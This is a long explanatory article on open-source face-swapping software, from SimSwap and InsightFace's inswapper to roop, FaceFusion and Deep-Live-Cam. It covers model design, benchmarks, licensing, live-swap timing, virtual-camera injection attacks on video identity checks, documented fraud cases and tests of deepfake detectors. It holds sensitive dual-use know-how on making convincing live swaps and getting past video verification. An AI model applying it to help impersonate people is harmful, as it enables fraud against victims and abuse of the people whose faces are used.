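# Open-source face-swap tools from SimSwap to roop, FaceFusion and Deep-Live-Cam

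## SimSwap and how face swapping came to need only one photo

Face swapping replaces one person's face in a photo or video with another person's and leaves the rest of the picture unchanged. The face that goes in is the source face, and the photo, video or webcam image that receives it is the target. A good swap takes only the person's identity from the source and keeps the target's expression, pose, gaze and lighting, which researchers call attributes. Film-makers, game studios, fraudsters and makers of fabricated pornography all have uses for the technique.

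Before one-photo methods matured, a convincing face swap took hundreds or thousands of pictures of the source person and hours of computing. Free programs can now make one from a single photo without training on that person, which researchers call a one-shot swap. SimSwap, a research model from 2020, was an early one-shot model with code that anyone could download. The programs that later became widely popular, beginning with roop, use a different model called inswapper, but SimSwap is the better example of how a one-shot swap works because its design is fully documented.

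### One decoder per person

At the end of 2017 a Reddit user called "deepfakes" was posting pornographic videos with celebrities' faces swapped in, as Mirsky and Lee recount in *The Creation and Detection of Deepfakes* (2020). The user's program, which the research literature calls DeepFakes, has one encoder, a neural network that compresses a picture of a face into a summary, and two decoders, which rebuild pictures from such summaries. Pictures of both people go through the same encoder, but each person has a separate decoder, which learns to rebuild only that person's face. Because the encoder is trained on both people, its summaries come to describe what the two sets of pictures share, such as a smile or a turned head. To swap the faces, the program encodes a frame of the target and passes the summary to the source person's decoder, which draws the source face with the target's expression.

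This works well, but each new source face requires training a new decoder. The program stores the source person's looks entirely in the weights of one decoder, which are the numbers the network learned in training. For the original program and two of its best-known descendants, Mirsky and Lee put the number of portraits needed for each retraining at 2,000 to 5,000.

One of those descendants, DeepFaceLab, became the standard tool of hobbyists and visual-effects artists. The paper *DeepFaceLab* (Petrov, Gao and colleagues, 2020) divides the work into three phases. Extraction finds the face in every frame of both videos, rotates and scales it to a standard position, and can cut away hair, fingers or glasses. Training then fits the shared encoder and the decoders. Finally, conversion puts each generated face back into the frame, adjusts the skin colour, blends the edge and sharpens the result.

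DeepFaceLab also offers a second network layout, because the plain two-decoder version did not pick up enough of the target's lighting. For its comparison with other programs, DeepFaceLab limited training to an average of three hours on one graphics card, using a lightweight model with faces 96 pixels across. It recommends far more data for the best quality, and the software accepts sets of up to about 100,000 images. Most private people, unlike film stars, have not left that much footage behind, so the method largely could not be used on them.

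### An identity vector in place of a decoder

Before SimSwap, several groups published one-shot methods, which needed no per-person training, in 2018 and 2019, but the results were mostly blurry or low-resolution. The strongest was *FaceShifter* (Li, Bao and colleagues, 2019), a single model that, once trained, could swap any pair of faces. *SimSwap* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2020) has the same aim and a simpler design.

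Chen and colleagues started from the DeepFakes design, whose weakness was that each decoder was tied to one source identity. They kept the encoder, used one decoder for everybody, and added the ID Injection Module between them, which takes the source person's identity as an input. The encoder turns the target image into a stack of grids, called channels, each of which records how strongly a learned pattern appears at each place in the picture. The module shifts those numbers towards the source identity, and the decoder turns them back into an image. After training, the weights stay the same whoever the source is.

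The module needs a description of the source person that doesn't depend on the particular photo. Chen and colleagues used ArcFace, a face-recognition network that Jiankang Deng and colleagues published in 2019. It turns a photo into a list of numbers, called the identity vector, that represents whose face it is. ArcFace is trained to give photos of the same person vectors that point in nearly the same direction, with an angular margin between them and the vectors of anyone else. FaceShifter also uses ArcFace for its identity vector. Li and colleagues argued that a recognition network trained on a very large number of ordinary photos captures identity better than a 3D model of the head.

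One photo can be enough because both networks have already been trained on many other people. ArcFace has learned to tell faces apart, and the swapping network has learned to draw a face that fits a given vector. The swapping network has to fill in whatever the photo does not show. A frontal portrait, for example, holds little information about a profile, and Mirsky and Lee note that methods with a single reference picture are prone to visible errors for this reason.

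The vector acts on the image through nine ID-Blocks in a row. Each is a residual block, a common building unit that adds a correction to whatever comes in, with one change: its normalisation step is adaptive instance normalisation, or AdaIN, a technique borrowed from programs that repaint a photo in the style of a painting. For a set of features F and an identity vector v, the formula is

AdaIN(F, v) = σᵥ × (F − μ(F)) / σ(F) + μᵥ

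Here μ(F) and σ(F) are the mean and standard deviation of one channel over the whole grid. Small trained layers compute the new scale σᵥ and shift μᵥ from the identity vector. Suppose a channel has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the value at some point is 3. Normalisation gives (3 − 2) / 0.5 = 2. If the source person's vector produces a scale of 1.5 and a shift of −1, the new value is 1.5 × 2 − 1 = 2. A point at the channel's mean becomes 0 after normalisation and then −1.

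The first point is still higher than the second after the operation. When the scale is positive, as it is here, AdaIN changes a channel's overall level and spread but keeps its spatial pattern. So the layout of the face, such as where the mouth is and how far the head has turned, has a good chance of surviving while the channel's statistics move towards those of another person. One pass changes rather little, so Chen and colleagues used nine blocks to make sure enough of the identity was transferred.

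### Training for two goals that conflict

The network cannot learn by comparing its output with a correct answer, because no photograph exists of the source person with exactly the target's expression and lighting. Chen and colleagues instead combined several losses, which are numbers that training is meant to reduce.

The identity loss measures how far the swapped face's identity is from the source's. The training program runs the swapped face through ArcFace and computes one minus the cosine similarity between the resulting vector and the source's vector. The loss is 0 when the vectors point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. A reconstruction loss applies when source and target show the same person, because the correct output is then the target image itself. An adversarial loss comes from a second network, the discriminator, which learns to tell generated faces from real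 ones, and this loss trains the generator to produce more realistic pictures.

None of these protects the expression or the gaze when the two people differ. A separate loss for each attribute would be one remedy, but it would need a separate measuring tool for each. Chen and colleagues adapted an existing technique called feature matching, in which the program passes two images through the discriminator and compares the numbers that its layers produce. They compared the swapped face with the target, and only in the later layers:

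L = Σ (1/Nᵢ) × |Dᵢ(result) − Dᵢ(target)|, summed over layers i = m to M

Dᵢ is the output of layer i, Nᵢ is the number of values in that output, m is the first layer kept and M is the last. The early layers of a discriminator respond to texture, close to the level of single pixels. Making the result match the target in those layers would make it look like the target person, which defeats the purpose. The deep layers respond to larger and more abstract features, including pose and expression. The method is called weak feature matching because it leaves out the early layers.

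No loss function removes the conflict between transferring the source's identity and preserving the target's pose and expression. A survey by Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Towards High Fidelity Face Swapping*, gives the extreme example of a program that returns the target image unchanged, which would score almost perfectly on pose and expression without swapping the face. A score for either identity transfer or preservation of the target therefore means little without a score for the other.

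### The FaceForensics++ test

Chen and colleagues measured identity and pose with a test that FaceShifter had introduced. It uses FaceForensics++, a collection of 1,000 YouTube videos and manipulated versions of them, made for detection research. The test takes 10 evenly spaced frames from each manipulated video, about 10,000 faces per method. For identity, a face-recognition network finds the face in all the original frames that is most similar to the swapped one, and the swap succeeds if that face comes from the correct source video. For pose, a second network estimates the head's angles in the swapped frame and in the target, and the error is the distance between the two estimates.

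| Method | Identity retrieval (higher is better) | Pose error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFakes | 77.65% | 4.59 |
| FaceShifter | 97.38% | 2.96 |
| SimSwap | 92.83% | 1.53 |
| SimSwap, all discriminator layers compared | 73.64% | 1.22 |
| SimSwap, no feature matching | 96.57% | 2.47 |

SimSwap beat DeepFakes on both identity retrieval and pose error without any training on the people in the videos. Compared with FaceShifter, it preserved identity somewhat less well but had roughly half the pose error. The last two rows are ablations, which change one component of the model and keep everything else constant. Applying the feature matching loss to all the discriminator's layers made the pose slightly more accurate but lowered retrieval by 19 points. Removing feature matching brought retrieval close to FaceShifter's but raised the pose error by more than half. The published SimSwap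 is one compromise between these two versions, and others would also be reasonable.

The comparison with FaceShifter needs more care, because the SimSwap table apparently mixes two rounds of measurement. Its FaceShifter figures are identical to those Li and colleagues published in 2019, but their paper gives DeepFakes 81.96% on retrieval and 4.14 on pose, where the SimSwap table has 77.65% and 4.59. The two teams' retrieval results for DeepFakes differ by about four points, and SimSwap and FaceShifter are only 4.6 points apart, so I would not give that gap much weight. SimSwap's lead on pose is about three times the discrepancy for DeepFakes and looks solid. Some of the 1,000 test videos also show the same person (Barack Obama appears in at least three), which can distort the retrieval score because it depends on finding the right video.

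SimSwap has aged better than most of its rivals. In a 2026 survey, Li and colleagues retested 14 methods on new 4K recordings of 1,291 people. On pairs from the same ethnic group in ordinary conditions, SimSwap had the lowest pose error, 2.14, and an identity retrieval score of 90.00%. Its retrieval score fell to 81.50% when one of the two videos had unusual poses, expressions or lighting. A model from the InsightFace project had the best retrieval score, 96.92%, with a pose error of 2.84. FaceShifter scored only 66.41%, but the survey used a public model of unstated origin, so that result may be a poor guide to the original. One newer method, a 2023 model built on diffusion, the technique behind most current image generators, scored 15.64%.

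### What the public code added, and what it could not do

FaceShifter had no official code release when Chen and colleagues made their comparison, so outsiders knew the strongest one-shot method mainly from its paper. In June 2021, Chen and colleagues opened a repository for SimSwap, a public project page with files, on the code-hosting site GitHub. An early copy of that page, *The official repository with Pytorch*, offers only the code for running the finished model, which was the part people needed to swap faces, and lists the training scripts as coming later.

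The project's later history comes from its change log, which the software index Ecosyste.ms reproduces. In July 2021 the developers fixed a visible border around the swapped face, with help from two outside users. They made video processing much faster in August and released a trial version for 512-pixel faces in November. In April 2022 they released the training scripts, advising users to run at least 400,000 training steps of 16 examples each, or at least 6.4 million examples in all. DeepFaceLab users had to train again for every new face, while SimSwap users could download a model that the developers had already trained.

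Mirsky and Lee had predicted in 2020 that both researchers and criminals would favour methods with public code. A notice on the SimSwap page limits the project to technical and academic use and asks people not to use it illegally or unethically. The licence also forbids commercial use, but neither restriction is technically enforced. By April 2025 the repository had 4,801 stars (GitHub's bookmarks) and 934 forks (copies that others can develop separately). Researchers also kept building on the design. *MotionSwap* (2025) describes a reimplementation with added attention layers, which help a network relate distant parts of an image.

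The original model worked on face crops of 224 by 224 pixels, so a face that filled a high-definition frame came out soft and lacking in detail. Methods of this type also change the inner face more reliably than its outline, so a source person with a much narrower jaw than the target's may be hard to recognise in the result.

SimSwap's results can also flicker in video, because it processes each frame separately and small differences between neighbouring frames can become visible. A 2026 benchmark by Li and colleagues tested for this on 30 clips of 100 frames, but on full 4K frames all 14 methods scored between 97% and 98.6%, a range too narrow to distinguish steady swaps from flickering ones. The practical advantage of processing frames separately is that the program never has to wait for later ones, so on fast enough hardware the same kind of model can work on a live webcam feed.

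## The inswapper model, roop and FaceFusion

Roop and FaceFusion, the programs that brought one-shot face swapping to a wide public, both use inswapper_128, a model from InsightFace. InsightFace is an open-source project for detecting, aligning and recognising faces. Its main maintainers are Jia Guo and Jiankang Deng, whose ArcFace network supplies SimSwap's identity vectors. Inswapper_128 does the swapping, while roop and FaceFusion split videos into frames, run the model on each one, clean up the result and provide a graphical interface.

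### What InsightFace released

InsightFace put a face-swapping demo on the web in September 2022. According to its change log, it added the model and a short example to version 0.7 of its Python package on 28 November. InsightFace's *About Us* timeline gives 2021 as the release year, but the change log is better evidence because it dates each version. The company may have had the model in-house earlier.

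The model needs one photo of the source face and returns a swapped face of 128 by 128 pixels. InsightFace advertised "one-line simple code" in the notes to its example, which puts the face of one man, Ross, on everyone in a picture. That line only calls the model. Users also had to install the package, download the model file separately and write a short program around the line, so at this stage they needed to know how to program.

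In April 2023 InsightFace moved the web demo to a Discord bot. At one point it also withdrew the Python example, describing it as "temporarily removed". InsightFace later restored the instructions to the notes, but with a warning that it no longer maintains the model or the demo code. For higher resolution, it sends users to Picsi.Ai, its own face-swapping product.

### What outsiders know about the design

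InsightFace's *The Evolution of Neural Network Face Swapping* (2025) describes inswapper as an encoder and decoder that transfer the source's facial features while keeping the target's attributes. It does not specify the layers, training data or losses. InsightFace's *Face Analysis Services & Licensing for Enterprise* advertises every InsightFace algorithm as peer-reviewed and reproducible, but the five papers it lists are about face detection and recognition, not inswapper.

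The model file reveals more, since anyone who has it can inspect the network's structure. The developer of *ReSwapper*, an independent attempt to rebuild the model, did this and documented two inputs. One is the target face, cropped and aligned, as a colour image of 128 by 128 pixels. The other is a list of 512 numbers for the source face, which the program computes as

s = vE / ‖vE‖

Here v is the identity vector from ArcFace, E is a 512 by 512 matrix stored in the model file, and the division scales the result to length 1. The vector has to come from the recognition network in InsightFace's buffalo_l package. Vectors from any other network give wrong results, presumably because the 512 positions mean different things in different networks.

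Inswapper therefore receives only what this network captures about the source person. In a recognition test that InsightFace published with the package, the buffalo_l network scored 94.70 on Caucasian faces and 74.96 on East Asian ones. Swaps might lose more of the likeness for East Asian source faces, but recognition scores alone cannot establish that.

SimSwap has the same basic arrangement, but so does FaceShifter, and the resemblance is no sign that inswapper contains SimSwap's code.

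*ReSwapper* also shows a way around the missing training recipe. Its developer suggests training the new network to reproduce inswapper's own results. On a mid-range consumer graphics card, 50,000 training steps take about 12 hours. At that speed, the longest-trained version shown, with 1,019,500 steps, would have taken about ten days. The only evidence of how close it comes to the original is a set of side-by-side pictures.

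### Open code, restricted weights and paid successors

InsightFace releases its code under the MIT licence, which permits commercial use, but allows its trained models to be used only for non-commercial research. Its terms for companies narrow this to "non-commercial academic research only". A business must buy a licence to use inswapper_128. People who swap a friend's face into a film clip for fun don't pay for one, though their use doesn't really count as research.

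The licence has had some effect on companies that distribute the model. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, disabled one copy of inswapper after a request from the model's author, noting that the weights had no licence allowing redistribution. RunDiffusion, which rents out AI software online, stopped supplying the file and told customers to provide their own. Neither step affected people who already had a copy, because the model runs on their own computers without contacting InsightFace.

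By 2026 InsightFace had several paid face-swapping products. Its *Face Swapping Solutions & Licensing* lists commercial licences for inswapper_128 and access to two better models, Dax and Evi. Customers send pictures to Dax and Evi through an online interface and do not receive the weights. InsightFace also offers real-time models for phones and Live Identity, which runs on a streamer's own graphics card. It reviews the intended use before granting a licence or access.

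FaceFusion's developers write in their *FAQ* that InsightFace decided for ethical reasons not to release higher-resolution versions of inswapper. That may well be true, since a company can cut off a customer of an online service but cannot recall a file. But InsightFace also sells higher-resolution face swapping, so outsiders can't tell whether the decision was purely commercial.

deepinsight's *inswapper-512-live* compares several of the models (deepinsight is InsightFace's account on GitHub). The last three columns are scores from 0 to 100.

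| Model | Output in pixels | Billion operations per face | Similarity to source | Realism | Match with target's attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| inswapper_128 | 128 × 128 | 174.7 | 86.9 | 63.3 | 78.8 |
| inswapper_512_live, base version | 512 × 512 | 12.1 | 87.0 | 73.7 | 80.1 |
| Dax | not given | not given | 92.5 | 86.0 | 81.5 |

The live model produces 16 times as many pixels with about a fourteenth of the computation, and its output resembles the source at least as closely. InsightFace built an iPhone app on it in August 2025 and a Mac app in November. The seller produced the scores itself, and the realism test favours the newer models because its pictures were 160 to 640 pixels across, so inswapper_128's output always had to be enlarged. Resolution alone does not as easily explain the gap in similarity between inswapper_128 and Dax.

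InsightFace's free software still includes some local face swapping. In May 2026, InsightFace added a desktop program to its Python package. The program is mainly for face recognition and photo albums, but it has a workspace for face swaps. Users have to download a swapping model first.

### From a single face to a whole video

A developer who uses the name s0md3v created roop and promised that it could swap a face in a video using one image, with "no dataset, no training" (s0md3v, 2023). Inswapper could already do this for a single cropped face, and roop added the steps needed to apply it to video.

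The program first splits the target video into frames and saves each as an image. A detection network finds the faces in a frame and marks five points on each one: the eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth. Roop rotates, scales and shifts the picture until these points lie at fixed positions in a square of 128 by 128 pixels. Inswapper requires every face to be in this standard position, even if the person in the video is leaning over.

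The source photo also goes through detection, and the recognition network then computes its identity vector. The same vector is used for the whole video. For each frame, inswapper takes the vector and the aligned target face and returns the swapped face as a small square image.

To put this square back, the program reverses the rotation and scaling and blends the new face into the frame with a mask, a map of numbers between 0 and 1:

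final pixel = m × swapped pixel + (1 − m) × original pixel

The blending weight m is 1 in the middle of the face, so only the new face is visible there, and it falls gradually to 0 towards the edge of the square. If the swapped pixel has a brightness of 200, the original one has 100 and m is 0.25, the result is 125. The gradual change hides the border, but the swap can still paint over a hand or a microphone in front of the face.

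An optional step sharpens the face with a second network, the enhancer. Finally, roop joins the frames into a video and restores the original sound.

A ten-second clip at 30 frames per second needs 300 swaps, one per frame, or 600 if the user replaces two people. Based on InsightFace's figure for the model, 300 swaps take about 52 trillion operations, not counting detection or sharpening. That explains why s0md3v warned that the basic version, which runs on the computer's main processor, would be "quite slow" and offered a faster one for graphics cards.

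Resolution is the larger weakness. Inswapper returns a face of 128 by 128 pixels, about a tenth as many pixels as a face that measures 400 by 400 in the video. Roop has to enlarge the swapped face about three times in each direction to fit, which makes it look softer than the hair and background around it. The enhancer can add sharp eyelashes and skin texture, but it generates them from what it learned on other faces, so the swap can look more real without looking more like the source person.

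Later versions of roop can also swap just one person's face in a video that shows several people. The user picks the face in one frame, and roop swaps only those faces in the other frames whose identity vectors are close enough to that of the chosen face.

### Roop's popularity and shutdown

s0md3v created the roop repository on 28 May 2023. By May 2025 it had 29,760 stars and 6,742 forks, about six times as many stars as SimSwap, whose repository was almost two years older. Stars say little about how many people ran a program. Still, the two programs do much the same thing from one photo, and the difference in popularity probably has more to do with packaging than with image quality.

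s0md3v also wrote *sd-webui-roop*, an extension that put the swap inside a popular interface for Stable Diffusion, a free image generator. Users could then generate a picture from a text description and give the person in it a real person's face without leaving the program.

By then, other developers could also change the project's files. According to the first shutdown notice, which survives in a fork of *Roop*, one of them published a "problematic video" in the project's documentation while s0md3v was taking a break, and it went unnoticed for two weeks. s0md3v called this a "complete breach of trust" and ended the project, not wanting to go on overseeing software "with such ethical issues". The notice does not name the developer or describe the video.

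A later notice on the original repository gives only a lack of interest or time as the reason, without mentioning the video or the ethical issues. Both versions say that people can still use the program but that it will get no more updates. The shutdown ended s0md3v's involvement, but the files stayed public, and roop's own code is under the GPL-3.0 licence, which allows anyone to change it and pass it on.

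### FaceFusion

The FaceFusion repository dates from 17 August 2023. GitHub does not list it as a fork (FaceFusion, 2023), but the site applies that label only to projects copied with its own fork function. A 2024 version of FaceFusion divided its work into "frame processors", as roop did, and many of its commands had the same names as roop's. This suggests that FaceFusion took over some of roop's code, or at least its design, though matching names can't show how much. By May 2025 FaceFusion had 22,756 stars.

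Roop was built around one swapping model, while FaceFusion lets the user choose. In 2024 the choices included inswapper_128, two versions of SimSwap and models from other research groups. Version 2.3.0 added a model called UniFace, better face alignment and a tool that fits a person's lips to a new soundtrack, according to NewReleases' *github facefusion/facefusion 2.3.0*. In 2025 the developers published their own models, called hyperswap, on Hugging Face in FaceFusion's *models-3.3.0*. These work at 256 by 256 pixels, four times as many pixels as inswapper, and having them makes FaceFusion less dependent on a model it does not control. Segmind now sells access to hyperswap as an online service, *HyperSwap Image Faceswap by FaceFusion Labs*.

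FaceFusion can also handle objects in front of the face, such as a hand. Its simplest mask is a box with soft edges, like roop's. An occlusion mask adds a network that recognises objects covering the face, and the program keeps the original pixels there. A region mask divides the face into parts such as skin, nose and lips, and the user chooses which to replace. Since version 3.1.0, released in December 2024, users can adjust the networks behind the occlusion and region masks, according to NewReleases' *github facefusion/facefusion 3.1.0*.

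RunDiffusion's *FaceFusion 3.0 Overview* (2024) reports that version 3.0 introduced a function called pixel boost in autumn 2024 to produce sharper faces. *FaceFusion Mobile model sets*, the documentation of a phone version, explains how it works. If the model works at 256 by 256 pixels and the user wants 512 by 512, the program aligns the face at the larger size and splits its pixels into four 256 by 256 pictures. The first picture gets every second pixel of every second row, and the other three get the pixels in between, so each shows the whole face in less detail. The model swaps the face in all four, and the program fits their pixels back together.

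The number of model runs grows with the square of the enlargement. Going from 256 to 1,024 pixels takes 16 runs per face, as does going from inswapper's 128 to 512, so the ten-second clip would require 4,800 inswapper runs instead of 300. Pixel boost preserves more of the target's fine detail but adds no information about the source face, because the model still generates faces at its original low resolution, several of them at slightly different positions.

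FaceFusion was still in active use in 2026. Its current version can queue many jobs and process files in batches, which suits people who make many swaps. The software's licence, OpenRAIL-AS, sets conditions on its use.

### How much skill the programs required

| Program | Setting it up | Making a swap |
|---|---|---|
| InsightFace's example, 2022 | Install a Python package and fetch the model file | Write a short program |
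| Roop, early version, 2023 | Install several developer tools, type commands and fetch the model file | Choose a photo and a video in a window and click Start |
| FaceFusion, 2026 | Work in a terminal, or pay once for an installer | Choose files and settings in a window |
| Picsi.Ai apps, 2025 | Install an app on an iPhone or Mac | Use the app's camera or editing screen |

Roop made face-swapping easy, but at first it was hard to install. In an early version, owners of AMD graphics cards had to build one component from source to use the faster mode. s0md3v refused to answer installation questions and told users to search the web. The developers later added that they could not cope with the number of requests, which suggests that many people without the necessary skills were trying to install it.

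FaceFusion's developers still warn that installation is not for beginners, but they offer Windows and macOS installers that spare people uncomfortable with a terminal the technical setup roop's first users had to do themselves. The program is free and the installers require a one-time payment, according to *FaceFusion*, a listing on the new-software site Product Hunt.

In a 2025 review, Dehghani and Saberi conclude that free packages with simple interfaces and ready-trained models let people with limited technical skills make realistic deepfakes. The history of both programs fits this conclusion for people who had already installed them. But the review did not test it on beginners, and the developers' warnings show that the setup kept some people from using the programs for years.

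The hardware has been less of an obstacle. FaceFusion's developers recommend a graphics card with at least 8 gigabytes of memory, which many gaming computers have, but some people try with less. Pinokio, a service that installs AI programs, lists 41 computers with known graphics memory in its *FaceFusion 3.5.4 checkpoints* up to March 2026, and at least 11 had only 2 or 4 gigabytes. The sample is small, and an entry does not prove that the swaps ran well. The phone version takes about 75 milliseconds per frame on a phone with a recent high-end chip, so the ten-second clip needs about 23 seconds, and a live picture would run at about 13 frames per second.

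## Deep-Live-Cam, live face swaps and fraud

Deep-Live-Cam is a free program that replaces the user's face in a live feed from an ordinary webcam with another person's face, taken from a single photo. The webcam image is the target, so the swapped face smiles, blinks and turns when the user does.

### August 2024

Deep-Live-Cam became famous within a few days in August 2024, during the US presidential campaign. Bernard reported in *Viral Deepfake Videos Driving Increased Fear Over AI* (2024) that users posted clips of themselves as Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, the actors George Clooney and Hugh Grant, and J.D. Vance, then the Republican candidate for vice president. The repository also briefly reached first place on GitHub's trending list, which ranks projects by recent interest, according to Biometric Update's *Free face swap tool goes to number one on GitHub*.

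On 9 August one user wrote on X that the program worked "almost flawlessly" and had taken five minutes to install. The post, which TechSpot reproduced, doesn't mention the user's computer or the software already on it. Five days later, Bernard wrote that installation was not plug-and-play, and TechSpot thought that users needed a basic understanding of programming. These accounts could each be right for different users. As with roop, installation was the hard part. Once the program is installed, according to the project's own introduction, *Deep-Live-Cam*, a live swap only requires choosing a face, choosing a camera and pressing a button.

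Goldman (2024), in *The AI election nightmare is just beginning*, quoted Ariel Herbert-Voss, a former OpenAI security researcher, who found the program unsettling because the swapped face stayed convincing as the light on it moved. That makes a fake harder to notice during a call. The effect follows from the design, since the model keeps attributes such as lighting from the target, and each new frame supplies the current lighting. The clips may overstate how well the program usually works, because people tend to post their best results. The program did not change the voice or mannerisms, so users had to imitate those themselves.

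### Old parts in a new program

Most of Deep-Live-Cam came from other projects. It uses inswapper to swap faces, as roop does, and the GFPGAN enhancer. In November 2026 it still listed InsightFace's Python package as a requirement.

Deep-Live-Cam probably took code from roop as well. Biometric Update reports that the news site Ars Technica described it as a fork of roop. GitHub's data, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, do not mark it as a fork, but as with FaceFusion, that does not rule it out. How much of roop's code remains is unclear. The Deep-Live-Cam repository dates from 24 September 2023, four months after roop's, so the program was more than ten months old when it went viral.

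Live swapping was older still. A developer known as iperov opened the DeepFaceLive repository in December 2020. The program mainly applies models already trained on one person, either ready-made or created by the user in DeepFaceLab. GitHub's *DeepFaceLive*, the project's page as of July 2024, also lists webcam swaps from a single photo. The Windows version came as a folder that ran without installation, apart from video drivers, which made it easier to set up than Deep-Live-Cam, the program that made the news.

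Deep-Live-Cam made the single-photo swap its main function, while DeepFaceLive offered it as one of several options and recommended training a model for a better match. Biometric Update reports that the chief scientist of ID R&D, which sells deepfake detection, needed two days to train a realistic face for a test of DeepFaceLive. Deep-Live-Cam also still had active developers, whereas iperov's repository had been read-only since November 2023. Its simple interface and the election-year clips of famous people probably contributed more to its success than any technical advance.

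Deep-Live-Cam had 39,728 stars and 5,810 forks on 9 November 2024. Two years later, Ecosyste.ms recorded 98,186 stars and 14,329 forks, so more than half of the project's stars came after the viral summer. In the year to November 2026, 32 people contributed 138 changes to the code, the latest on 8 November.

### 33 milliseconds per frame

With a recorded clip, a face-swapping program can take as long as the user is willing to wait, but a webcam at 30 frames per second delivers a new frame about every 33 milliseconds. In that time, a program that handles one frame at a time has to find the face, align it, swap it and blend it back. If this takes 50 milliseconds, the program manages only 20 frames per second and has to skip every third frame. The program can compute only the source photo's identity vector before the call begins.

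Based on InsightFace's figure for inswapper, 30 swaps per second require about 5.2 trillion operations per second. The DeepFaceLive page mentions graphics cards capable of 35 trillion per second for another of its live functions. In theory, the swap would use about 15% of such a card's capacity. Real programs never reach a card's theoretical speed, and detection, blending and especially the optional enhancer also take time. A live user may have to choose between a sharper face and smoother motion.

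A live face swap needs a short delay as well as a high frame rate. A program can work on several frames at once, each at a different stage. Three stages of 30 milliseconds each would keep up with the webcam, but every picture would come out 90 milliseconds late. DeepFaceLive's notes on GitHub warn users of such a delay. Unless the sound is delayed too, viewers hear the words before they see the lips move.

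A live program also cannot use later frames to smooth out an error, because they do not exist yet. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (Firc, Drtil and colleagues, 2026) lists the typical faults: flicker, errors at the edge of the mask, a face that loses its likeness when the head turns far, and trouble with objects in front of the face. Biometric Update noticed necks of the wrong size in the viral clips. The swap changes only the face, so the neck is still the user's own.

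DeepFaceLive shows its result in a window on the user's screen. To get such a picture into a video call, users need a virtual camera, which is software that presents a processed video stream to other programs as if it came from a webcam. Virtual cameras have many innocent uses, such as adding captions or graphics to a broadcast. But because of them, a bank that checks customers by video cannot assume that the stream shows what is in front of a lens.

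Security specialists call this an injection attack. It differs from a presentation attack, in which someone holds a photo, a mask or a screen in front of a real camera. Firc and colleagues point out that the international standard for testing defences against presentation attacks does not cover injection through a virtual camera. A service that has passed such a test may therefore still be vulnerable to a live swap.

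### Evidence of use in fraud

Evidence about fraud with these programs varies in strength. The strongest evidence identifies the program used. Weaker evidence shows that someone swapped a face live, but not which program they used. Phone apps and commercial software can also swap faces live, so a live swap alone does not show that someone used Deep-Live-Cam or inswapper. The weakest evidence attributes a fraud only to "AI" or "deepfakes".

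*Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild* (Pirogov and Artemev, 2025) comes closest to linking named programs to fraud. Pirogov and Artemev write that fraudsters particularly favour swaps that need no training on the person, and they chose SimSwap and inswapper to represent this method in their test. Both work at Sumsub, a company that sells identity checks and presumably sees many attempted frauds. Their remark makes criminal use of these free models plausible, but they give no cases or counts, and Sumsub has an interest in the threat looking serious.

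A police or court record naming a program would be far better evidence, but the case that reporters most often mention alongside Deep-Live-Cam does not provide one. An employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call on which everyone else, including the chief financial officer, was fake. The fraud became public in February 2024, six months before most people had heard of Deep-Live-Cam. Biometric Update, TechSpot and Bernard all mention the fraud, but none of them connects it to the program or establishes whether the faces on the call were swapped live or recorded in advance.

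The evidence for live swaps by unidentified programs is stronger. In August 2026 Spain's national police announced the arrest of a man in Murcia. According to the headline of Europa Press' *Detenido al fallar la máscara facial de IA* (2026), he was arrested because his "AI facial mask" failed. He allegedly made 38 attempts to impersonate 30 people in live video checks at a company that issues digital certificates, according to SC Media's *Cybercriminal caught after face-changing software glitch exposes identity* (2026). People in Spain and other EU countries use such certificates for legally recognised electronic signatures, so an impostor who obtained one could sign documents in someone else's name.

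The man's face-changing software failed briefly, and his real face appeared on camera. SC Media does not give the cause, but programs that process each frame separately are prone to this kind of failure. If the program detects no face in a frame, it can output the original picture. One unaltered frame in 30 seconds of good video may be enough to expose the user if a person or program is checking every frame.

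The swap was part of the suspect's larger operation, which also involved forged documents, altered photographs and more than 320 phone lines across 24 devices, many of them registered under stolen identities. SC Media does not report how many of the 38 attempts succeeded or which software was used. Police seized an encrypted laptop that may eventually allow them to identify the software.

Scammers also use live face swaps in romance scams. 404 Media's *The age of realtime deepfake fraud is here* describes footage of a young man at a laptop who appears to an elderly woman on Skype as a much older, bearded man. The footage shows both the man and the screen, so it is good evidence of a live swap, but it can't show which program he used. Belshaw's *Real-time deepfake videos for fun and exploitation* quotes a WIRED article about similar videos by scammers known as Yahoo Boys. Some of them used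 laptops and others used a face-swapping app on a phone, so at least part of this fraud does not depend on desktop programs like Deep-Live-Cam. The fakes varied in quality, and some were obvious.

The largest of these cases involved a romance-scam ring in Hong Kong, where police announced 27 arrests in October 2024 and estimated the victims' losses at about $46 million. Police said members of the ring changed their faces on video calls to pass as the attractive women in their online profiles. The calls were one step in a long deception that also involved written messages and fake investments. The live swaps may have helped win the victims' trust, but nobody can say how much of the loss they caused. It is not clear from the case which program the ring used.

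Other cases involve manipulated faces but no live swap. A Dutch court heard in March 2026 that a man had opened 46 accounts at the bank ABN AMRO in other people's names. DutchNews' *Man opened 46 bank accounts using deepfakes and stolen IDs* (2026) reports that he got past the bank's selfie check with doctored images of his own face. He took some of the identity documents from social media and got others from people who had answered his advert for a flat in Amsterdam. The fraud is well documented, but a selfie check does not require a live video swap.

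The FBI counted 22,364 complaints in 2025 that mentioned AI, with losses of nearly $893 million, or about $40,000 per complaint. These totals cover every kind of AI, including cloned voices and machine-written messages, and do not show how much of the money was lost to swapped faces. They also depend on what victims noticed, so they may miss people who were fooled by a good live swap and include people who wrongly blamed AI for an ordinary lie. A few very large losses can also raise the average. A single fraud the size of the Arup case would make up almost 3% of the total.

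### Two tests of defences

One defence is a detector, a network that estimates whether a picture is fake. Pirogov and Artemev tested six detectors whose code and weights anyone can download. They made more than 500,000 fake images by using SimSwap and inswapper to swap faces in photos from three public collections of real faces. They paired people of the same gender and, in one collection, also of similar age and the same race. They ran each detector with its published weights and settings.

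The results are given as AUC, the probability that a detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random real picture. A score of 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Fewer than half of the six detectors scored above 0.6, and the worst scored 0.5, though all six had been close to perfect on older test collections. Even JPEG compression, which many pictures undergo when people save or send them, could lower the scores significantly.

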